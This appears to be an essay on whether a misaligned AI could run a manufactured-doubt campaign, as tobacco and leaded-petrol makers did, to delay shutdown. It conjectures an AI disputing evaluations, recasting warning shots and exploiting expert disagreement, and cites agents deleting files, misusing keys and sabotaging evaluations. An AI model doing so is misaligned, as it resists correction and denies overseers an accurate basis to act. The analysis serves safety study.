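# Manufactured-Doubt Campaigns as a Model for an AI Disputing Evidence of Its Own Misalignment

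## The question, and why agreement among many parties matters

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a finding that an interested party creates or inflates to delay action on it. The sugar industry, for example, drew attention away from sugar's part in heart disease by blaming dietary fat. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared that campaign with those of the tobacco industry, the coal industry, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and a group of scientists around the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming. Of the 28 tactics they counted, five appeared in every campaign: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable people, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic language and influencing government. A company can use all five without proving its product safe, and it benefits as long as the people who could restrict the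 product still think the question is open.

Could an AI system do the same with evidence of its own misalignment? An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Mild cases already occur in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that use access keys they should not, or delete files, when working on difficult tasks. It speculates that such agents are trying to look successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives.

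Developers look for this sort of conduct with evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. A tester might give an agent a programming task, leave a forbidden shortcut within reach, and see whether the agent takes it. Other evidence comes from unplanned incidents, including warning shots, which fall short of catastrophe but give evidence of a larger danger. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on AI companies that turn their own research over to AI, reports that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Those attempts could count as warning shots.

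A withholding party is a person, company or government that can deny an AI something it needs. Examples are the utility that powers a data centre and the cloud company that rents out the servers. Each party has a cut-off threshold, which is the strength of evidence at which it would act or a rule would require it to. Suppose a cloud company believes that an AI on its servers would, if misaligned, do ten times as much damage as a shutdown would cost. By a simple calculation, the company should shut the AI down once it thinks misalignment is more than 10% likely, because the expected damage (probability times size) then exceeds the cost. Suppose test results raise its estimate to 15%, and a run of plausible objections then lowers it to 8%. That is enough to keep the servers on, even though nobody has persuaded the company that the AI is safe.

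### Why dependence on people looks reassuring

An AI without robots or factories of its own needs people to supply it with power, chips and repairs, so it seems that people could always stop it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had compared losing a conflict with a far superior intelligence to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in a post that an AI that caused this would be killing itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step has only a few key firms, and much of the know-how is in the heads of engineers who learned it by apprenticeship.

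Perhaps the AI could learn to do all of this itself. But it could not be confident of its skill without practice, and people would notice the practice. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to find out that an AI is manufacturing semiconductors than that it is deceiving you about its aims. The post makes this comparison as a point in favour of safety, but it also implies that an AI that only argued, and took no physical steps, would be doing what people find hardest to detect.

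AI Impacts' argument gives a far-sighted AI a reason to keep people alive, but leaves open whether those people would ever use their position. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that they would. He imagines a hostile AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. To build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. Lee says any such project would be "noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat". He concludes that the sensible precaution is to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure.

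In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how long this dependence will last. They debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, thinks this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He suggests that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She wants someone to track that number as it falls, because once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough.

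The forecasts matter here because they indicate how long a delay would have to last. If Cotra is right, an AI that could keep the dispute going for ten years might never have to win it. If Lee's median is right, the AI would have to sustain doubt for half a century. That would be difficult, though some of the industry campaigns did last for decades.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, doubts that an off switch offers much protection, even against AIs no smarter than people. His argument in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts with how many AIs there could be. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million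 years. So whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before earning any money to rent more. Karnofsky chose these figures to illustrate a scenario for about 2036, and they are at least as uncertain as the forecast behind them. But his conclusion would hold even if they were quite far off, since a tenth as many copies would still outnumber any army.

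He accepts that the possibility of unplugging servers would hinder hostile AIs, but he expects that a large population of them could protect some computing capacity from shutdown, partly with the help of human allies. If it became obvious to everyone that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, he writes, people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. He does not count on this, because people might see AIs gathering resources and doing some unethical things while "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous".

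Although they seem to disagree, Lee and Karnofsky both think that people could do a great deal against a hostile AI if everyone recognised it early. Lee expects that people would recognise it, because armies are hard to hide. In response to the hope that a takeover could be stopped early, Karnofsky compares it to revolutions, which give warning signs but still move from quiet to open fighting very fast.

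Cotra gives another reason to doubt the reassurance. In her essay proposing self-sufficiency as a milestone, she grants that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Rulers have generally depended on the labour of the people they ruled. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI still needs the few people left in its supply chain, so this dependence could also be disputed.

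### Who would pull the plug

Cutting off supplies requires a decision, and somebody can delay that decision by disputing the grounds for it. *Un-unpluggability* comes close to this objection. The essay grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, where officials asked whether we could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. Most of it lists properties that make a system hard to switch off, such as speed, redundancy and the ability to copy itself. One of these properties is social, in that other things people value come to depend on the system, which gives those people a reason to resist its removal. This raises the question "who is the 'we' that intends to unplug the system?", which is underdeveloped in the essay by its own account. According to the essay, collective action is hard even when the case for it is fairly clear, as with climate and energy, and the more ambiguous a risk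 is, the harder it is to agree on what to give up to address it.

Agreement among many parties matters less if one party can shut the model down alone. A developer that holds the only copy can do so, and a campaign of doubt would then have to sway that developer. Agreement matters more once copies run for thousands of customers in data centres belonging to several companies in several countries. A cloud company that acts alone may lose the business to a rival and stop nothing, and a government that acts alone may fear handing an advantage to another government. The evidence then has to convince the most reluctant party whose cooperation the others need, so doubt has to work only on that party. Models of joint action quantify how the difficulty grows as more parties must agree. Chip suppliers are few, so a single refusal to supply chips could have more effect, but only over the years it takes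 existing processors to wear out.

Lee's phrase "noticed and stopped" treats two events as one. One of his readers stated the underlying assumption that political enemies would forget their quarrels and unite against an AI plot as soon as anyone suspected one. They might do so against a robot army, but it seems much less likely when the evidence is a set of disputed test results.

Some of the hesitation would exist even without an AI encouraging it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Because this dilemma already exists, a misaligned AI would only have to keep policymakers waiting.

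### Three routes to delay

An AI that wanted to prolong the wait could contest evaluations, recast warning shots as bugs or hoaxes, or exploit disagreement among experts.

AI evaluations are already open to honest criticism. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues add that models also exploit loopholes in the tests. A clean result may mean only that the model recognised the test, and critics can dismiss an alarming one by calling the scenario contrived. That objection has some basis, since CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, acknowledges that the most concerning behaviour appears only in deliberately constructed stress tests. The primer finds it more worrying that researchers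 cannot fully explain the behaviour or be confident of preventing it. The first tactic Goldberg and Vandenberg describe is to play up flaws in a study that barely affect its outcome. In AI testing, the flaws may affect the outcome a good deal, so outsiders will struggle to tell opportunistic critics from conscientious ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that AI agents could also sabotage evaluations outright, which, if successful, would leave no bad result to dispute.

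A warning shot is easy to dispute because, by definition, the worst did not happen. Somebody can always describe the event as only a fault that engineers have since fixed, or as something a researcher provoked. Redwood Research treats it as a form of misalignment when an AI agent deletes files it was meant to leave alone, and notes that the AI company Anthropic calls such conduct "overeagerness". The two descriptions suggest rather different responses, though both may be honest. People may also suspect a hoax. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that tobacco executives in 1953 chose to ask for more evidence, whereas AI companies flood public debate with potential future risks. A reader convinced by this has a reason to dismiss the next alarming incident report as publicity.

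Dismissal does not always work. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, recalls that an American rear admiral called the Soviet satellite Sputnik "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The public disagreed, and Congress put billions into education within a year. But the essay argues that an AI incident would probably not unite people in the same way now, because different groups are watching for different dangers and opponents can reframe an event before the public takes it in. Sputnik also led to a race, so even a warning that everyone recognises may not produce restraint. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls it quite plausible that no warning shot will bring about an adequate response. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics of AI risk said that an escalating series of incidents, ending with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion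 in damage, would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. These figures are second-hand, and people are poor at predicting how they would react to a disaster. If they are even roughly right, some of the parties withholding agreement may be so far from convinced that no campaign is needed to keep them from agreeing.

Experts already disagree, so an interested party would not have to invent that either. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that most researchers are uncertain how likely misalignment is to arise by default. They differ over how hard it will be to give the right rewards in training to a machine that is smarter than people and thinks very differently from them. The party could leave the researchers' statements unchanged and make sure that a hesitant official kept seeing the reassuring ones.

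### A conjecture, and the evidence that bears on it

Nobody has documented an AI running such a campaign. The idea that one could is a conjecture, and its premises might be false. The AI would have to pursue its aims over long periods, reach decision-makers, and argue well enough to influence them. In the usual account, it would also have to know that it was misaligned. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* considers the possibility that an AI would not know this, and gives it a low but not negligible probability. Such an AI might still sincerely dispute the evidence against it. This would cause the same delay, although the doubt would no longer be "manufactured". Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that they could not always establish intent even for companies.

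The evidence is therefore indirect. Company archives record what executives knew about tobacco and leaded petrol while they were disputing it. Many governments had to decide whether to act together on contested science about climate and ozone. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how much distortion it takes to delay a joint decision, but the models' assumptions may not match any real set of regulators. Experiments on people measure how far doubt, or an argument written by an AI, shifts opinion, usually over a short time and with little at stake. Tests of AI systems can show whether they slant their accounts of evidence about AI. The incidents of 2026 are closer to the situation in question, because companies, officials and critics had to interpret ambiguous events as they unfolded. Existing rules for stopping an AI specify, with varying clarity, who would have to be convinced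 and of what.

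## What company archives show about tobacco and leaded petrol

Nobody can tell from a public denial alone whether the speaker believes it. Internal documents help a great deal, because they are dated and their writers expected only colleagues or lawyers to read them. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied in a television interview that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies. The company's vice-president for research had told him otherwise two years earlier. Without the internal record, Cullman might have seemed unaware of the research. American appeal judges cited both the denial and the earlier warning in a 2009 fraud ruling, which Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* excerpts.

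Companies rarely hand over such records willingly. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm used by the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, stole some of them. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, an unknown person calling himself "Mr. Butts" then sent them to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Lawsuits forced companies to release far more, and the university's Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco-company documents. For leaded petrol, historians rely more on conference proceedings, hearings, published science and the papers of the industry's chief scientist, because the manufacturers argued much of their case in public.

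### Tobacco: a promise of more research

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung-cancer patients in London hospitals smoked far more than people without the disease. Other researchers produced similar results, and some induced cancer in animals. By late 1953 *Reader's Digest* and *Life* had reported the findings to a wide audience. That December Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, telegraphed the heads of the other large companies and asked them to help plan a joint response.

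The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) gives the fullest account of what followed. It sets out what government lawyers hoped to prove in their fraud suit against the industry, so it presents the prosecution's side, but it quotes the companies' own papers at length. The executives met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December, and several of them met again the next day. (PBS's *A Council of War* gives only the second date.) They judged the problem "extremely serious and worthy of drastic action". One large company, Liggett, stayed away because its managers thought it best to ignore the controversy.

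A planner at Hill & Knowlton wrote that the industry had only one problem, "confidence, and how to establish it", during "a perhaps long interim when scientific doubts must remain". The planner did not expect any argument, even a carefully balanced one, to calm a frightened smoker. On 24 December the firm proposed that the companies set up a joint research committee and announce it both as news and in advertisements. PBS reports that in a memo of the same date the firm regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health". The executives accepted the proposal four days later. These papers prove that the executives chose a public relations remedy before their committee had studied anything, but not that they already knew that cigarettes caused cancer.

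The companies published the result on 4 January 1954 as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, under the title "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They conceded that "doctors of professional standing" had carried out the recent experiments on mice. An earlier draft said "unquestioned professional standing", but the editors cut "unquestioned", according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. The companies then cited distinguished authorities as saying that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which was responsible, that nobody had proved smoking was one of them, and that the statistics used against cigarettes could equally well be used against other aspects of modern life. In their own name, the companies added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

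In 1954, an honest sceptic could have agreed with some of what the tobacco companies said about smoking and lung cancer. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the government's lawyers argued that scientists had established the link by the early 1950s, but the trial judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the evidence grew from 1953 and produced a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964 (Kessler, 2006). She also found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence before then while publicly denying any link. Their claim that experts disagreed was therefore fair for a while, but they kept making it after the consensus had formed.

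The advertisement also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies promised that a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would run its research, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the industry. But its first chairman, vice-chairman and treasurer were tobacco executives, and its secretary came from Hill & Knowlton. Each cigarette maker pledged an initial quarter of a cent per thousand cigarettes it had produced in 1953, or $250,000 for every 100 billion. Members could change most of the committee's bylaws by majority vote, but needed unanimity to alter its stated purpose of assisting research and giving the public facts. Within three weeks of the advertisement, an assistant attorney general wrote to ask for details of the committee's plans, and Hahn sent him a statement of its aims.

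A promise of research has a practical advantage over a denial. Scientists nearly always want more data, so a company that asks for more sounds scientific. It can also keep asking indefinitely unless somebody says in advance what result would settle the matter. The tobacco companies named no such result in the Frank Statement, so they could welcome each new study and still describe the question as open.

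Tobacco companies could also influence which studies took place. The Department of Justice alleged that the industry selected researchers in advance and steered money towards irrelevant work or work that favoured its position. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a 1995 article, examines projects that lawyers had helped to select. The mathematician Theodore Sterling, who received industry money, argued in 1978 that blaming cigarettes had diverted attention from toxic substances at work. Trinity College notes that he did not disclose the funding in the article. The historian Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the industry created a scientific controversy through such ties with academics. At trial the companies replied that their promises had been sincere and that they had kept them for decades.

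The method had some precedent. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

Some tobacco company employees were uneasy about withholding data. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, asked whether a company that pleaded "not guilty" or "not proven" could justify withholding data on cigarette smoke because the data might hurt its finances. SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* reproduces the passage. He reasoned that if the company really believed smoke caused no disease, it had already implied that the data were harmless. Others looked for something to tell customers. In January 1964, after the Surgeon General published his report, George Weissman of Philip Morris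 wrote a memo proposing answers that would give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* quotes the memo.

### "Doubt is our product"

The best-known document in the archive, a proposal from 1969, contains the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the facts that the public had already absorbed. Archive records show that it came from Brown & Williamson, though accounts differ about which company produced it. Lawyers number the pages they exchange in a lawsuit, and SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces these nine pages, numbered 690010951 to 690010959, to the Brown & Williamson collection. The next pages in the sequence are a memo in which John Burgard, the company's executive vice-president for sales and public relations, ordered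 the project. The proposal is unsigned. SourceWatch's stated guess is that Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, wrote it with help from colleagues.

The rest of the text makes it less certain that the slogan was a confession that the company knew it was wrong, which is how people usually read it. The writers hoped to establish a controversy and then "put across the real facts about smoking and health", and a companion paper describes the belief that smoking causes lung cancer as a "false conviction". Marketing staff may have been lying even to colleagues, or they may have persuaded themselves. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of what its writers believed, though it is good evidence that they planned to create controversy. The plan was also narrower than its fame suggests. It was to put text defending smoking into cigarette advertisements, and the company developed such advertisements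 for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

Fred Panzer did public relations for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body. In a 1972 memo to the institute's president, he wrote that the industry had relied for nearly twenty years on a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch quotes the passage from the court's opinion. Panzer described the aim accurately, but executives often did deny the charge.

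The clearest proof of bad faith comes from the later dispute about secondhand smoke. In 1981 an independent study found a significant correlation between secondhand smoke and lung cancer, and the Tobacco Institute claimed in advertisements and press releases that a statistical error had invalidated it. According to findings upheld on appeal, consultants told the institute and two companies that the institute knew there was no such error and that the study was correct. Without the internal records, a statistician could have shown that the criticism was mistaken but not that the critics knew it.

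Keeping the question open also affected what the companies sold. The Department of Justice alleged that Liggett spent twelve years and $15 million developing a cigarette called XA, which Liggett's own tests suggested was much less carcinogenic than its ordinary brands. According to the department, Liggett dropped XA before launch after Brown & Williamson threatened Liggett's "very existence". A safer cigarette would have implied that the others were dangerous. If the allegation is right, the companies had to police each other to maintain doubt about the evidence, since one defector could have ended the dispute.

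The tobacco campaign ended in the courts. American states sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, instead of arguing over whether cigarettes had harmed particular smokers, who could be blamed for their own choices. Mississippi sued first, in 1994. The essay *Taming Tobacco* describes the 1998 settlement, in which the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, the last of which had disputed the evidence on secondhand smoke. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that Kessler later barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding these bodies under other names.

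The tobacco case is relevant to AI because it shows that an interested party can delay action by keeping a dispute open, even if everyone involved agrees that the question is important and deserves study.

### Leaded petrol: who has to prove what

The makers of leaded petrol adopted a different strategy almost thirty years before the Plaza meeting. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Lead was a known poison. In October 1924 five workers died and about thirty others fell ill, several of them hallucinating, after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. New York City and several other authorities banned leaded petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had formed to sell the additive, suspended sales while the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called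 a conference.

The conference in Washington on 20 May 1925 debated whether the thin exhaust of ordinary cars would harm the public over many years, which nobody had had time to find out. Nobody there seriously disputed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill a refinery worker. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from Cincinnati who advised the industry, said the companies would stop selling the product if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but should not have to give up something so valuable because of opinions. Later writers call this the Kehoe rule or the Kehoe paradigm. In practice, it meant that lead would stay in petrol until somebody proved it was doing harm.

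A rule like Kehoe's decides which side must prove its case and who bears any harm until the question is settled. Under his rule, the evidence would come from the public's exposure to leaded petrol. Critics of the industry wanted the reverse. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, in cars that depended on it, before the public or the government noticed.

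Cumming appointed a committee of experts, which examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. In January 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol. It cautioned that longer exposure and wider use might produce different results, and asked for further studies at public expense, but Congress never funded them. Sales resumed, and research into the harms of leaded petrol was left largely to companies that would lose money if harm was found.

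Kehoe did most of that work. He was the Ethyl Corporation's medical adviser and directed the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont had helped to found. His laboratory dominated American research on lead in petrol for about forty years. He fed volunteers measured doses of lead and found that they excreted more as they took in more. He also tested Mexican villagers who had no contact with cars and found a good deal of lead in them, but they were a poor comparison group because they ate from lead-glazed dishes. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body kept it in balance, and that nobody was harmed below about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. American health authorities now single out a child for attention at 3.5 micrograms per 100 millilitres.

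No outsider with comparable data challenged Kehoe until 1965, when Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, published "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man". Patterson had used traces of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and had to build an extremely clean laboratory because lead from the surrounding air and dust kept ruining his samples. He argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones, and estimated that an ordinary American carried about a hundred times as much lead as people had before industry. If he was right, Kehoe's comparisons could not reveal the harm, because everyone in them had already been exposed. Kehoe reviewed the manuscript and recommended publication, apparently confident that others would refute it. The American Petroleum Institute, which had supported Patterson's earlier work, stopped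 funding him, and in 1971 the National Academy of Sciences left him off its expert panel on lead in the air.

Patterson had shown that exposure was abnormal, but Kehoe's rule required evidence of injury. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, looked for it in children who seemed healthy. He and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns, because lead stays in teeth long after it has left the blood. In 1979 they reported that 58 children with high lead in their teeth scored about four IQ points lower than 100 children with low lead, after adjustment for family background. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated children with more lead in their teeth as more distractible.

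The study drew heavy criticism, some of it on ordinary scientific grounds, such as how Needleman had selected the children. In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Defendants in a lead-pollution lawsuit had earlier hired both as experts. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him of misconduct in 1992, though it criticised how he had described his methods, and a federal inquiry later reached much the same conclusion. Reanalysis did not overturn his main result. His accusers may have been sincere, but the case took years of his time, and other researchers could see that the same might happen to them.

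By then the United States had nearly finished removing lead from petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency first ordered reductions in 1973. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm, which in effect overturned Kehoe's rule. The agency cut the permitted lead by about 90% in 1985 and 1986, and the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021.

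Kehoe's rule raises the level of proof needed to act, whereas tobacco's campaign attacked belief in the harm itself. The cloud company described earlier would shut down an AI once it thought misalignment more than 10% likely. A campaign like tobacco's would lower the company's estimate from 15% to 8%. A rule like Kehoe's would leave the estimate alone and raise the threshold, say to 95%, so that even an official who thought misalignment more likely than not would have to wait. If the product's defenders also run the studies, evidence strong enough to reach 95% may never appear. Where the burden of proof should lie is still debated in AI policy.

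### Which techniques are general

Leaded petrol offers a rough test of Goldberg and Vandenberg's inventory because it was not among the five campaigns they compared. Several of the five tactics common to all those campaigns fit it well. The lead industry had reputable scientists on its side and influence in government, and its defenders attacked the design of Needleman's study. Some tactics that Goldberg and Vandenberg found in four of the five campaigns also fit. Kehoe defined how others should measure exposure or harm with his threshold of 80, and the industry could blame other causes, such as old paint or lead occurring naturally in food.

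Only three tactics in the inventory each appeared in just one campaign. Climate sceptics of the 1980s refuted arguments that their opponents had not made. The tobacco industry changed its product to make it look healthier, and it misused the principle that correlation does not establish causation. The product change seems to depend on what a company sells. Makers of "light" cigarettes could advertise less tar because smokers unconsciously compensated by puffing harder or more often, which would not work with petrol. *Taming Tobacco* includes the argument about causation in a template that the makers of leaded petrol and fossil fuels also followed, so Goldberg and Vandenberg may have found it only once because of the cases they picked.

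The essay also claims that leaded-petrol producers borrowed their strategy from tobacco. That may be right for the fight over children's IQ, but Kehoe stated his rule in 1925, before the tobacco companies had a research committee to imitate. The list of 28 tactics has no separate entry for his rule or for an industry's near-monopoly on research. Both are easy to miss, because an investigator looking for misleading statements may not find any. Kehoe proposed his rule openly, and it sounded reasonable to many people in the room.

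Goldberg and Vandenberg's data do not establish their claim that the five shared tactics are the most effective ones. A tactic may be common because it is cheap or obvious, and they chose campaigns that other researchers had already documented well, which probably leaves out many that failed. Their inventory is more reliable as a list of things to look for, though they stress that honest people use some of the same methods. Health advocates also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences, and a critic who points out a flaw in a study may be right. Goldberg and Vandenberg therefore give more weight to combinations of tactics, and to serious ones such as hiding incriminating results. Evidence of hidden results usually appears only in internal documents, and they admit that it would be hard to build a case without those documents.

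Company archives also separate the people who manufacture doubt from those who repeat it, often without knowing where it came from. A journalist can repeat it by giving both sides equal space, and an official by passing on an industry briefing. The archives are good at identifying the manufacturers but much less informative about the people who repeated the doubt, who may have supplied most of what a legislator heard.

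### How long action took, and how much of the delay was due to doubt

The length of the delay depends on which finding starts the clock and which action stops it.

| Campaign | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Doll and Hill's study, 1950 | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | 14 |
| Tobacco | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | Settlement with the states, 1998 | 34 |
| Leaded petrol | Refinery deaths, 1924 | First federal order to reduce lead, 1973 | 49 |
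| Leaded petrol | Patterson's article, 1965 | Near-removal in the United States, 1986 | 21 |
| Leaded petrol | Refinery deaths, 1924 | End of road use worldwide, 2021 | 97 |

Governments did act in the meantime. Congress, for example, required warnings on cigarette packets in 1965 and passed a law in 1970 banning cigarette advertisements on television and radio. Still, Cotra thinks AI could probably do without people within ten years, and even the shortest interval here is longer than that.

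But we can't tell how much of this time was due to doubt without knowing how the same decades would have gone without the campaigns. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so researchers would have needed time to trace it to smoking anyway. Nicotine is addictive, which kept many people smoking after they had accepted the danger. Cigarettes and petrol also brought in large sums for companies and governments, and legislators from tobacco states had reasons to protect growers whatever they thought of the science. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes significant delays to industry disinformation. That is very plausible, but such judgments rest on internal documents that mainly record what companies tried to do.

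The tobacco industry has also delayed regulation without relying much on doubt about the science. When Australia required plain cigarette packets in 2011, the companies claimed that the government had taken their trademarks. They lost in the country's highest court the next year, but Philip Morris pursued a separate case under an investment treaty until 2015. *Taming Tobacco* credits the eventual progress against smoking to the combination of lawsuits, health campaigns, journalism and regulation, rather than to better science. If so, removing the doubt earlier might have saved less time than a reader of the archives would expect.

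The companies have since argued that doubt had little effect. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes their later defence in court that everyone knew smoking was harmful, so a person who started in 1962 or 1972 had only himself to blame. This argument served the interests of the companies, which had spent those years telling the public that the question was open, but it could be partly true. Some smokers might have suspected the danger, and doubt would still have mattered if, much as Weissman had hoped, they used the industry's arguments as an excuse to keep smoking.

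Archives are also incomplete in ways that are hard to correct for. The appeal judges upheld findings that the tobacco companies had concealed research and destroyed documents, and the Department of Justice accused them of sending papers through lawyers to keep them secret. Historians can study only the documents that survived, and these come mostly from companies that were sued, so an industry that never faced a large lawsuit may look more honest than it was. Even with millions of pages, the trial judge relied mainly on circumstantial evidence that senior officials knew their statements were false or misleading. Direct proof, such as the warning to Cullman, was less common.

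The end of leaded petrol in the United States shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of evidence. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins these converters. Carmakers therefore needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effect on children's IQ. General Motors, which had helped bring leaded petrol to market, had a commercial reason to get rid of it four years before Needleman published his study.

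## What climate and ozone show about action by many governments

A country that took lead out of its petrol cleaned its own air, whatever its neighbours did. Greenhouse gases and ozone-destroying chemicals spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of the cuts, while every country benefits, including those that cut nothing. No government could solve either problem alone. Yet in 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that destroy ozone, only thirteen years after chemists first warned about them. Oil companies heard a detailed warning about carbon dioxide in 1980, but the world burns more fossil fuel now than it did then.

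Manufacturers disputed the science in both cases. If doubt alone could stop a coalition from forming, the ozone treaty should have failed too.

### What the oil industry heard, and what it published

On 29 February 1980 the carbon dioxide task force of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, met at LaGuardia Airport in New York. The institute's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980) records that Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio sent representatives. John Laurmann, an engineer from Stanford University, told them to expect a barely noticeable warming of about 1°C by 2005, 2.5°C by 2038 with major economic consequences, and 5°C by 2067 with "globally catastrophic effects".

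Laurmann acknowledged in his slides that the error in climate models was "very large" and that nobody could yet forecast changes for particular regions. He argued for early action mainly because new energy sources take decades to win a large share of the market. If serious harm was about fifty years away, the world had no time to spare. But he added that this depended on whether the theory about markets was right and on how much weight people gave to the future, which economists express as a discount rate. At 3% a year, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $23 today, and at 7% it counts as about $3. An executive could therefore have accepted all of Laurmann's physics and still argued honestly for waiting.

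Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too* notes that Bruce Bailey of Texaco suggested the task force might help to write ground rules for cleaner fuels, so the group did not begin with denial.

*Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (Franta, 2021) compares the briefing with *Two Energy Futures*, a policy booklet the institute published six months later. In the booklet, the institute acknowledged that some scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet, but claimed that others, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, were "more sanguine". Sagan and his colleagues had actually estimated that people had cooled the Earth by about 1°C over thousands of years by clearing forests and creating deserts. Cooling it by another degree would require stripping or ruining nearly all the remaining land, and would offset only part of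 the warming from fossil fuels. The booklet also omitted Laurmann's forecasts. Franta has worked as a consultant in climate lawsuits, but readers can check the misrepresentation of Sagan's work by looking up his article.

Franta also cites a background paper that the institute prepared in 1979. It predicted that natural variation in the weather would hide the warming until about 2000. The industry's experts therefore had reason to know that insisting on seeing the warming before acting would mean a delay of roughly twenty years.

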